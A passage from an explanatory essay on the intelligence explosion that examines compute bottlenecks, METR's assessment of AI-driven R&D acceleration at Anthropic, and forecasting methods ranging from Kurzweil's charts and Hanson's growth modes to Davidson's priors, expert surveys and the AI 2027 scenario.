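With a hundred times as much labour and no more computing power, R rises only to 1.98, and no amount of extra labour can raise it above 2. If σ is 2, the same increase in labour raises R to about 30. A low σ would therefore stop an explosion that depends on software alone, even if r appeared to be well above 1 while people did the research and companies were buying more chips.

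Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they tested whether the companies used more computing power per researcher when it became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their baseline model gave a σ of about 2.6, meaning that labour can replace computing power quite easily. They then assumed that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at the scale of the largest current AI models, which need more computing power every year. This gave a σ of about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra chips.

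The data came from four companies over ten years, and changing one assumption reversed the conclusion. The choice between the two models depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a technique that works on a small model also works on a large one, they need few tests on large models. Better software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of any given size, which eases the shortage as long as the largest models don't grow just as quickly.

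The supply of chips can also grow. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI figure that the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. A chip shortage may therefore limit progress to the speed at which companies can build and power data centres. That would rule out a thousandfold improvement over a few weeks but not a large acceleration over several years.

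Whitfill later wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) with Tom Cunningham and seven other economists. The paper divides the feedback into separate effects and examines whether their combined strength is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". In a METR research note (2026) about the paper, Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain effect is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The simple equation leaves out this uncertainty because it assumes that R rises in step with A.

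They also list ways an acceleration could fizzle out, such as a shortage of data, or models that get better at AI research but not at anything else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose" and a first draft. The paper lists facts that AI companies could publish to improve the estimates.

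According to the note, people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, and others mean a process that needs no people. A claim that it has begun may therefore be true only in the first sense.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an R&D Automation Index that many people take as a measure of self-improvement. The index is the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

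Automation can rise a long way without much effect on the speed of research. Suppose the automated 26 per cent of the work takes no time, while people do the remaining 74 per cent one task after another, as slowly as before. Research then goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It would go 10 times as fast at 90 per cent automation and 100 times as fast at 99 per cent, so most of the gain comes at the end. In practice, AI also speeds up research by helping with the tasks that people still lead, but experiments slow it down because they take time however quickly anyone writes the code.

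The index also stops at 100 per cent. A company could reach full automation, become several times faster and then continue at that new speed for years. The growth equation predicts this if r is 1. For this reason, Chan (2026) and his co-authors at the research group GovAI treat the extent of automation as something that could affect AI progress, not as a measure of it. Experts at a workshop in July 2025 disagreed about what the level of automation means. Newman, Khan and colleagues report in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers think fully automated research is on its way, while others see the use of AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

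*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering work by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. The rest comes from more computing power and more spending on data.

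Anthropic's other figures warrant the same caution. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but warns that an eightfold rise in the amount of code overstates the real gain. Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

Staff estimates are higher still. Anthropic employees reported being about four times as productive with an earlier model, Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean the company was indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls this very unlikely.

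The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of what AI systems can contribute without a company's help. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 successive improvements made the training 33 times as fast. The AI evaluation group METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took around 5,600 hours, or three years of one person's time.

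METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing power each and had them try to improve on the March 2026 record. The models made only small contributions. The task was hard because people had already found the easy improvements. More capable models have appeared since.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic has also set a marker based on speed rather than the level of automation. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the marker is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

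In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

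METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, thinks that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate appears in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's main findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

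Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one score. On this index, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* gives METR's estimate of AI's share as perhaps 80 per cent.

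AI's 80 per cent share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is 0.72. If only that part counts, the acceleration is roughly 1.7, slightly short of the marker of two, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could easily be above or below two. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says only that it is "plausible" that the models of July had crossed the early-warning threshold, and agrees that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

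The size of the acceleration depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The index may also favour Anthropic. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's version contains more coding and agentic tasks (ones where a model works through many steps by itself) than Epoch AI's.

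Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises further doubts raised by METR itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also says its figure could be too low for future years if AI takes over more of the research.

The figures about Anthropic come from different people, and outsiders can check very few of them:

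| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Claude writes more than 80% of merged code (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Staff are 12 times as productive with the best internal model (October 2026) | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| Capabilities grow 1.9 times as fast | METR, from scores that Anthropic supplied |
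| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | METR's judgement, from evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted |

The twelvefold figure comes from polls on the messaging service Slack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this is double the figure staff gave a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

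The growth equation gives another reason for doubt. If better algorithms used to supply 70 per cent of progress, and the other 30 per cent continued at its old pace, algorithmic progress must have become about 2.3 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast. Twelve times the research input should have made algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast if λ is 0.5, or 6.5 times if λ is 0.75. The comparison is crude, since the polls cover one month and the index a whole year. But it suggests that the staff overestimate their gains, or that something else, perhaps a shortage of chips for experiments, keeps most of the gains from reaching the models.

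METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or chips that would stop progress in the next twelve months. This finding bears directly on the dispute over σ, but METR isn't confident in it because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

The redactions are the main weakness of the assessment. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's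 conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement, and they have some reason to trust it. METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. It has also contradicted Anthropic more than once. In a May review, METR (2026) said the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

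Anthropic had incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress, but crossing the marker it had set would require it to have expensive safeguards in place.

### Faster or accelerating?

An intelligence explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising as better models do better research, for example from two times the old rate to three and then to five. Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, that alone is not an explosion, and the data so far show only one change in the rate.

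The AI blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for that change in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. The best scores on Epoch AI's index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Only OpenAI's scores sped up at that time. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and both companies' scores rose at a roughly steady rate before and after the change. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale training in reasoning a year later than OpenAI did.

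Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the idea of the Singularity some support. In April, Epoch AI fitted several curves, including straight lines and curves that steepen without limit, to four measures of AI capability, then tested each curve on data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, not to AI doing research.

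METR argues against a single breakthrough partly because the acceleration has lasted. Rodriguez explains that new hires, new data or a research advance might have started it but could not have sustained it for so long. But OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, and it began when AI systems were still poor at helping researchers with their code. The persistence is therefore about as likely on nostalgebraist's account as on METR's, so it does little to favor either. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not, and it accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate rose again with no new training method, the increase would be much harder to explain without feedback from AI.

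### Benchmarks and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmarks measure the right thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he examines data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He mainly criticises forecasts that extrapolate METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the task length at which its AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts imply.

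He explains that testers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, so benchmarks leave out much of the mess of ordinary work. For example, testers might ask a model to make a program run faster and then time the result. A researcher first has to decide whether that program is worth improving, and may have to ask colleagues why someone wrote it that way.

A common answer to sceptics is that they see only the products on sale. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies have more powerful models internally and run them with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public can use. That is a good answer to someone who judges AI by public chatbots, but it doesn't affect Naam's argument, because his data come from inside the companies.

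AI can speed up research without doing long tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that their gains came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous work. An assistant that reliably finishes one-hour jobs could save a researcher several hours a day and still fail at every job that takes a week. AI could therefore double the speed of research even if it can complete only short real tasks on its own. That limit is harder to reconcile with a forecast that AI will soon do all the research, which is the condition under which the growth equation predicts an explosion.

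Naam also uses little data from Anthropic, where METR measured the doubling. He says this is because Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. So OpenAI and Google might be behind Anthropic, or Anthropic might look just as slow if it published comparable data.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) draws on METR's tests of public models and adds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Current tests may understate progress because they are too easy to detect some improvements, or overstate it because they reward skills that matter little in a laboratory. If research depends mostly on the messy work that Naam describes, a model could gain many points on well-specified tasks while R, the research input in the growth equation, barely increases.

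## How can anyone forecast an event that has never happened?

Measurements of AI research stop at the present, so anyone who wants to know when an intelligence explosion might come, or how fast it would go, has to extrapolate. Forecasters have used trends, historical upheavals, the number of years researchers have spent without success, expert opinion, and month-by-month scenarios. Their dates range from the end of 2027 to after 2100.

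### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book opens with charts of the great turning points in life and technology. Each chart plots how long ago a turning point happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so the stretch from ten million years ago to one million takes up as much room as the stretch from a hundred years ago to ten. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil takes this as evidence of acceleration. His date for the Singularity, 2045, comes from a separate projection of computing power.

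The data in one of the central charts came from Modis, the physicist who had kept his distance from the "cult". He acknowledges the data's weaknesses. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. Of the other three, he supplied the dates for one himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis pooled 302 events and looked for clusters, which gave him 28 milestones.

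He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, so that a milestone brings more change the sooner the next one follows. He fitted two curves to the result. One was an exponential, and the other was the growth rate of an S-curve, which climbs like an exponential, peaks and then falls. Both fitted the past about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts:

| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
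|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

If the exponential trend had held, milestones would have been six days apart by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. Modis points out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones due by 2018 never appeared. In 2022, Modis still expected the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

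Four years later he had changed the list. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) uses 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He counts AI as the latest, dates it to 2023, and expects the next around 2050. He concludes that the pace of change may be at its peak. But he chose the date for AI himself, and that choice affects his conclusion. In 2012 he wrote that no candidate for the next milestone was in sight. AlexNet won its image-recognition contest that autumn. If AI dates from 2012, the gap since the Internet milestone of 1995 shrinks from 28 years to 17, and a slowdown is much harder to see.

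### Does every exponential level off?

Modis also has a more general objection, which is that exponential growth always turns into an S-curve. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth depends both on the size X already reached and on the room left below a ceiling M:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \alpha X\left(1 - \frac{X}{M}\right)$$

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. By the time the S-curve is clearly below the exponential, by about 15 per cent, X has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling and can grow only about sevenfold more. Modis thinks the trends Kurzweil relies on are near this point because they already have a serious impact on society, which he argues a process can't have before it has completed a tenth of its growth.

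Computers are a counterexample. They were already handling airline bookings and guiding spacecraft around 1970, when the best chips held a few thousand transistors, less than a millionth of the number they hold today.

Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will eventually level off, but he expects this to happen after the Singularity. The dispute is therefore about where they will level off, which is hard to estimate from early data. An S-curve that Modis fits to world population since 1950 levels off near 9 billion, while one he fits to population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow less than eightfold before it stopped. Intel's largest processor that year had about 3 billion, and by 2021 Apple was selling a laptop chip with 57 billion, about 19 times as many.

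### A chart that always ends today

In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that one of Kurzweil's milestone charts stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took the objection further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the Singularity arriving that year.

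This happens because the horizontal axis measures time back from the date the chart is drawn. If each event comes halfway between the previous one and today, the events fall 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago, and so on, with gaps that shrink toward zero. On logarithmic axes this pattern is a straight line, and the line would end at the present in whatever century someone drew the chart.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that you can't extend a line when the time axis is logarithmic, and that the charts show only that acceleration has occurred. To forecast, you need to plot a measured quantity, such as the computing power a dollar buys, on a linear time axis and check that the technology behind the trend won't reach its limits.

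He is right about the axes, but his reply means that the most famous picture of the approaching Singularity can't be used to predict when it will come. It may not even show acceleration. Modis, playing devil's advocate against his own data, suggests that events may cluster near the present because people remember recent ones better. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list. If every generation thinks this way about its own inventions, the chart would look much the same with or without real acceleration, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

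### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's dated predictions are easier to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and counted 127 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who had studied forecasts of when AI would arrive, asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions for 2009, and they judged about half of them right. Another group of volunteers rated more than half of the predictions for 2019 false.

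Part of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil expected people in 2009 to carry computers in their clothes and jewellery, and whether he was right depends on whether a phone in a pocket counts. Getting even half right would be respectable for predictions made ten years ahead about a fast-moving industry.

His numerical forecasts leave less room for argument. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), his own data show that his forecast of how much computing a dollar would buy in 2023 was off by a factor of about a hundred. But his prediction that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 seemed eccentric in 1999 and is now fairly ordinary. None of these results tests the claim that machines will set off an intelligence explosion by improving themselves, because no prediction about that has come due.

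### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the most widely used trend in current forecasts. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI model on the same tasks. It fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Plotting the horizons of successive models against their release dates gives the trend.

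In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doublings then came faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the horizons at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time.

Extrapolation from here takes one line of arithmetic. A month of work is about 167 hours, so a model with a horizon of 16 hours needs

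$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

to reach it. That takes just over a year if the horizon doubles every four months, and two years if it doubles every seven.

By May 2026 the best models had reached the limits of the test. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because too few of its current tasks were that long. Longer tasks are expensive to create because they require paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one. So it became hard to tell whether the trend was speeding up just when that would have been most useful to know.

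Naam's objection to benchmarks would apply even if the measurement were accurate. An AI with a one-month horizon on the test might still be unable to do a month of a researcher's work.

### Earlier accelerations

Robin Hanson, who attributes human success mainly to culture, looks for precedents in economic history. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years and found that a few periods of steady exponential growth fit them well. He calls these periods growth modes. Each was far faster than the last:

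| Growth mode | Economy doubles every | Number of doublings | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

Hanson forecasts the next mode of growth by assuming that it will resemble the earlier ones. If it speeds up growth by a factor of 60 to 250, an economy that doubles every 15 years will instead double every three weeks to three months. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, gives a range of a week to a month, which is shorter than this arithmetic implies. Industry had already lasted for more doublings than hunting or farming, which would make a new mode overdue. Hanson also considers the growth of animal brains before humans, which doubled 16 times, and this comparison gives a date of about 2075.

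Hanson thinks machines that match people at most mental work would be enough for all of this, even without superintelligence, because factories can build workers much faster than parents can raise them. He expected such machines to come from copying human brains into computers, and he gave little weight to the idea of a single program that rewrites itself.

The reference class contains only three growth modes and two changes between them. An economist in 1700 who knew only about the change from hunting to farming would have expected the next mode to be 250 times as fast as farming, doubling output every 3.6 years. Industry actually doubled output every 15 years. Even the number of modes depends on the formula. When Hanson used a simple sum of exponentials, he needed a fourth one with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found difficult to match to anything in history.

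He tested his approach by using only the data up to 1900. One formula predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The formula he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the shift to industry forty years too late. He concluded that the method is less reliable about timing than about growth rates. This check was fairly easy, because industry was well under way by 1900. Predicting a new mode before it starts is harder, and two cases are too few to test whether the method can do it.

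The oldest numbers are also very uncertain. Economists estimate ancient output from ancient population, and for the time before 10,000 BC Hanson had only two population estimates, which came partly from genetics. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled such data doubted that people learned more from sophisticated mathematics than from "hand-wavy verbal debate". In the later version of his paper, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly" suggests a new mode within the next century.

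Other people have fitted the same history with a single curve that keeps steepening. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that economic growth over the last half-century has also fallen far behind its long-run trend.

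Whether this slowdown will last is a matter of judgement. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, pointed out in a study that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. In a related analysis, it argued that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another acceleration, because growth has sped up so much over the whole of history. That is a good reason not to give explosive growth a probability of zero, but it doesn't show how likely such growth is.

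### Seventy years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) asks what probability someone who knows almost nothing about how AI works should give to AGI being built in the coming years. His hypothetical person has been in isolation since 1956, when the field of AI began, and hears once a year that nobody has yet built AGI.

Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the next prophecy of the end a chance of 1 in *n* + 2, is the obvious tool. But it implies that the founders of AI should have expected a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd. Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible starting point. If the chance in the first year was 1/*m*, and *n* years have since failed, the chance for the next year is

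$$\frac{1}{m+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case where *m* is 2. To get the chance of success within ten years, multiply together the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{10}{m+n+9}$$

If *n* = 70 (the years from 1956 to 2026) and *m* = 300, the ten-year chance is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. If *m* = 100, it is 10/179, or 5.6 per cent.

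The result depends much more on *m* than on the seventy years of failure. With *m* = 300, those years reduce the annual chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Anyone who thinks AGI is extremely unlikely in the next decade must therefore have thought from the start that it would take centuries, or must have other evidence about AI. The common argument that people have been promising AI since the 1950s and still haven't built it is weak by itself.

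To choose *m*, Davidson looked at other ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central value. He also tried counting each 1 per cent increase in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system, as an attempt, so that a fast-growing field makes many attempts in a year. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4 per cent when he counted years, 8 per cent when he counted researchers' work and 15 per cent when he counted computing power. After he combined these estimates and allowed a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, his overall estimate was 8 per cent, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

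Forecasters can also choose how fast the estimate should fall. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures. Under the rule above, her estimate drops to 1 in 200. If she had been more confident in her starting figure, as though she had already seen ten successes in a thousand attempts, it would drop only to 1 in 110.

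The rule leaves out everything people have learned about AI. Between 2021 and 2026 AI systems learned to write working software and win medals in mathematics competitions, yet the rule counts those years as five more failures and lowers the probability of success. One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong objected that AI research never had a clear first trial, so the chance of succeeding at it is meaningless. The objection is too harsh if the rule is meant only to provide a starting point, which is all Davidson claims. Someone who starts at 8 per cent still has to take account of the evidence the rule leaves out.

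### Asking the experts

A survey uses more of this evidence because the respondents know the field. Researchers choose a population, such as everyone who has published at a major AI conference, ask its members for dates or probabilities, and report the median.

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked survey respondents directly about the intelligence explosion. They presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of the respondents thought there was at least a roughly even chance that the argument was broadly correct. The answers in the 2023 survey were similar.

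Respondents to the 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues gave much more cautious answers to other questions. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of matching them, and a 20 per cent chance that the world's rate of technological improvement would increase explosively in the same two years. Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey had also found a median of 10 per cent for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, but 75 per cent within thirty. A person can consistently accept the feedback argument and expect the process to take more than two years. People may also agree more readily with a persuasive paragraph than with the number that follows from it.

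The wording of the question also has a large effect on the dates people give. The dates for "every task" and "every occupation" differ by almost seventy years. People asked to name the year in which the chance reaches 50 per cent also tend to give earlier dates than people asked to state the chance for a given year.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median chance of 80 per cent that most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40 per cent (half of 80) than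 to 50. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

Superforecasters and AI experts both have a poor record of forecasting AI benchmark results. In a tournament the institute held in 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

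This is a reason to move the experts' dates earlier, but perhaps not by much, because benchmarks have improved faster than AI's usefulness at work, and the panel's AGI question is about work. The superforecasters' experience may also help them less here than with elections, because they gained it on questions that settle within months and resemble earlier ones.

### A scenario with dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company whose AI takes over its own research. They started from estimates of how much computing power companies would have. They then estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder, able to do a company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. For each later stage, they estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI, and divided that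 time by how much AI would be speeding up research by then. For example, a step that would take people four years takes less than ten months if AI has made research five times as fast.

In AI 2027, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they did not think the events were more likely than not to happen by then. Many readers nevertheless took the title as a prediction.

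Detail of this kind makes a scenario easy to check but unlikely to come true in full. The chances of its steps multiply, as with Chalmers's premises, so a story with ten steps at 90 per cent each has only a 35 per cent chance. Yet readers often find a more detailed story more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability, although every case in which an invasion is followed by a break in relations is also a case of a break in relations.

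In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, while most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At that pace, events that the scenario placed 32 months after April 2025 would take about 49 months and arrive in the spring of 2029. This assumes that the pace stays the same, but a process that feeds on itself could catch up or fall much further behind.

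During 2025, the authors had already moved their dates later. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then moved them earlier, after estimating that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but shifts in both directions within a year show how uncertain the dates are. The authors also graded their own forecast, as Kurzweil did, although they reported a shortfall and he reported a success.

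### What happens after the date?

Most public argument is about when human-level AI will arrive, but an intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast AI would improve after that. Two people can agree that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and still expect very different things in 2036.

Davidson's priors cover only the time until the first success, so they can't show how fast change would be afterward. Modis's latest S-curve implies slow change after AI, with the next great milestone 27 years later, but only because he assumes that historical change is now at its fastest. The time-horizon trend measures how quickly AI is approaching a given level. An explosion would require the doubling time to keep shrinking, and reasoning models could explain its single drop from seven months to about four.

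Hanson's forecast of speed is the most dramatic, but it is about economic growth. He calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and could grow a millionfold in the two years after that. An economy could grow this fast with billions of machines no cleverer than people, and a superintelligence could exist for some time before it had built enough factories to show up in economic statistics. His dates and speeds therefore can't be compared directly with those in forecasts of intelligence.

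The surveys and *AI 2027* disagree about how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. The median researcher in 2016 gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would become vastly superhuman within two years of reaching human level, whereas in the scenario the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about nine months. The survey gives no reasons for its figure, but *AI 2027* explains its own, including how much each generation of AI speeds up research, so a critic can change one number and see how the forecast changes. If returns to research fall quickly or there are too few chips for experiments, that step could take many years, even if the superhuman coder arrived on time.

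## Is the Singularity a scientific hypothesis, and what would test it?

Forecasts that disagree this widely are useful only if someone can eventually find out which was right. Some critics think this is impossible, and that the Singularity is therefore not a scientific subject.

### A chariot in Mesopotamia

*Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense* (Sumpter, 2013) is a guest post by David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, published that October on the blog of Olle Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg. Sumpter imagines someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago who sees a wheeled chariot for the first time. She predicts vehicles without horses, tracks across the whole planet, and flying machines with a bomb that can destroy a city. All of this will come true, but Sumpter thinks her neighbours are right to call it nonsense,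 because seeing a chariot gives her no evidence about bombers. If she predicted a four-wheeled wagon instead, she could test the prediction by building one.

Sumpter uses "nonsense" to mean a claim with too little data behind it, whether or not it is true. Scientists build a model, test its predictions against data and revise it, and he saw none of this in the writing on the intelligence explosion.

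The chariot would have rolled past whether or not anyone would ever build a bomber, so it is no evidence either way. The forecast was improbable mainly because it was so detailed, and a general one such as "Vehicles will get faster" would have been much more likely to be right.

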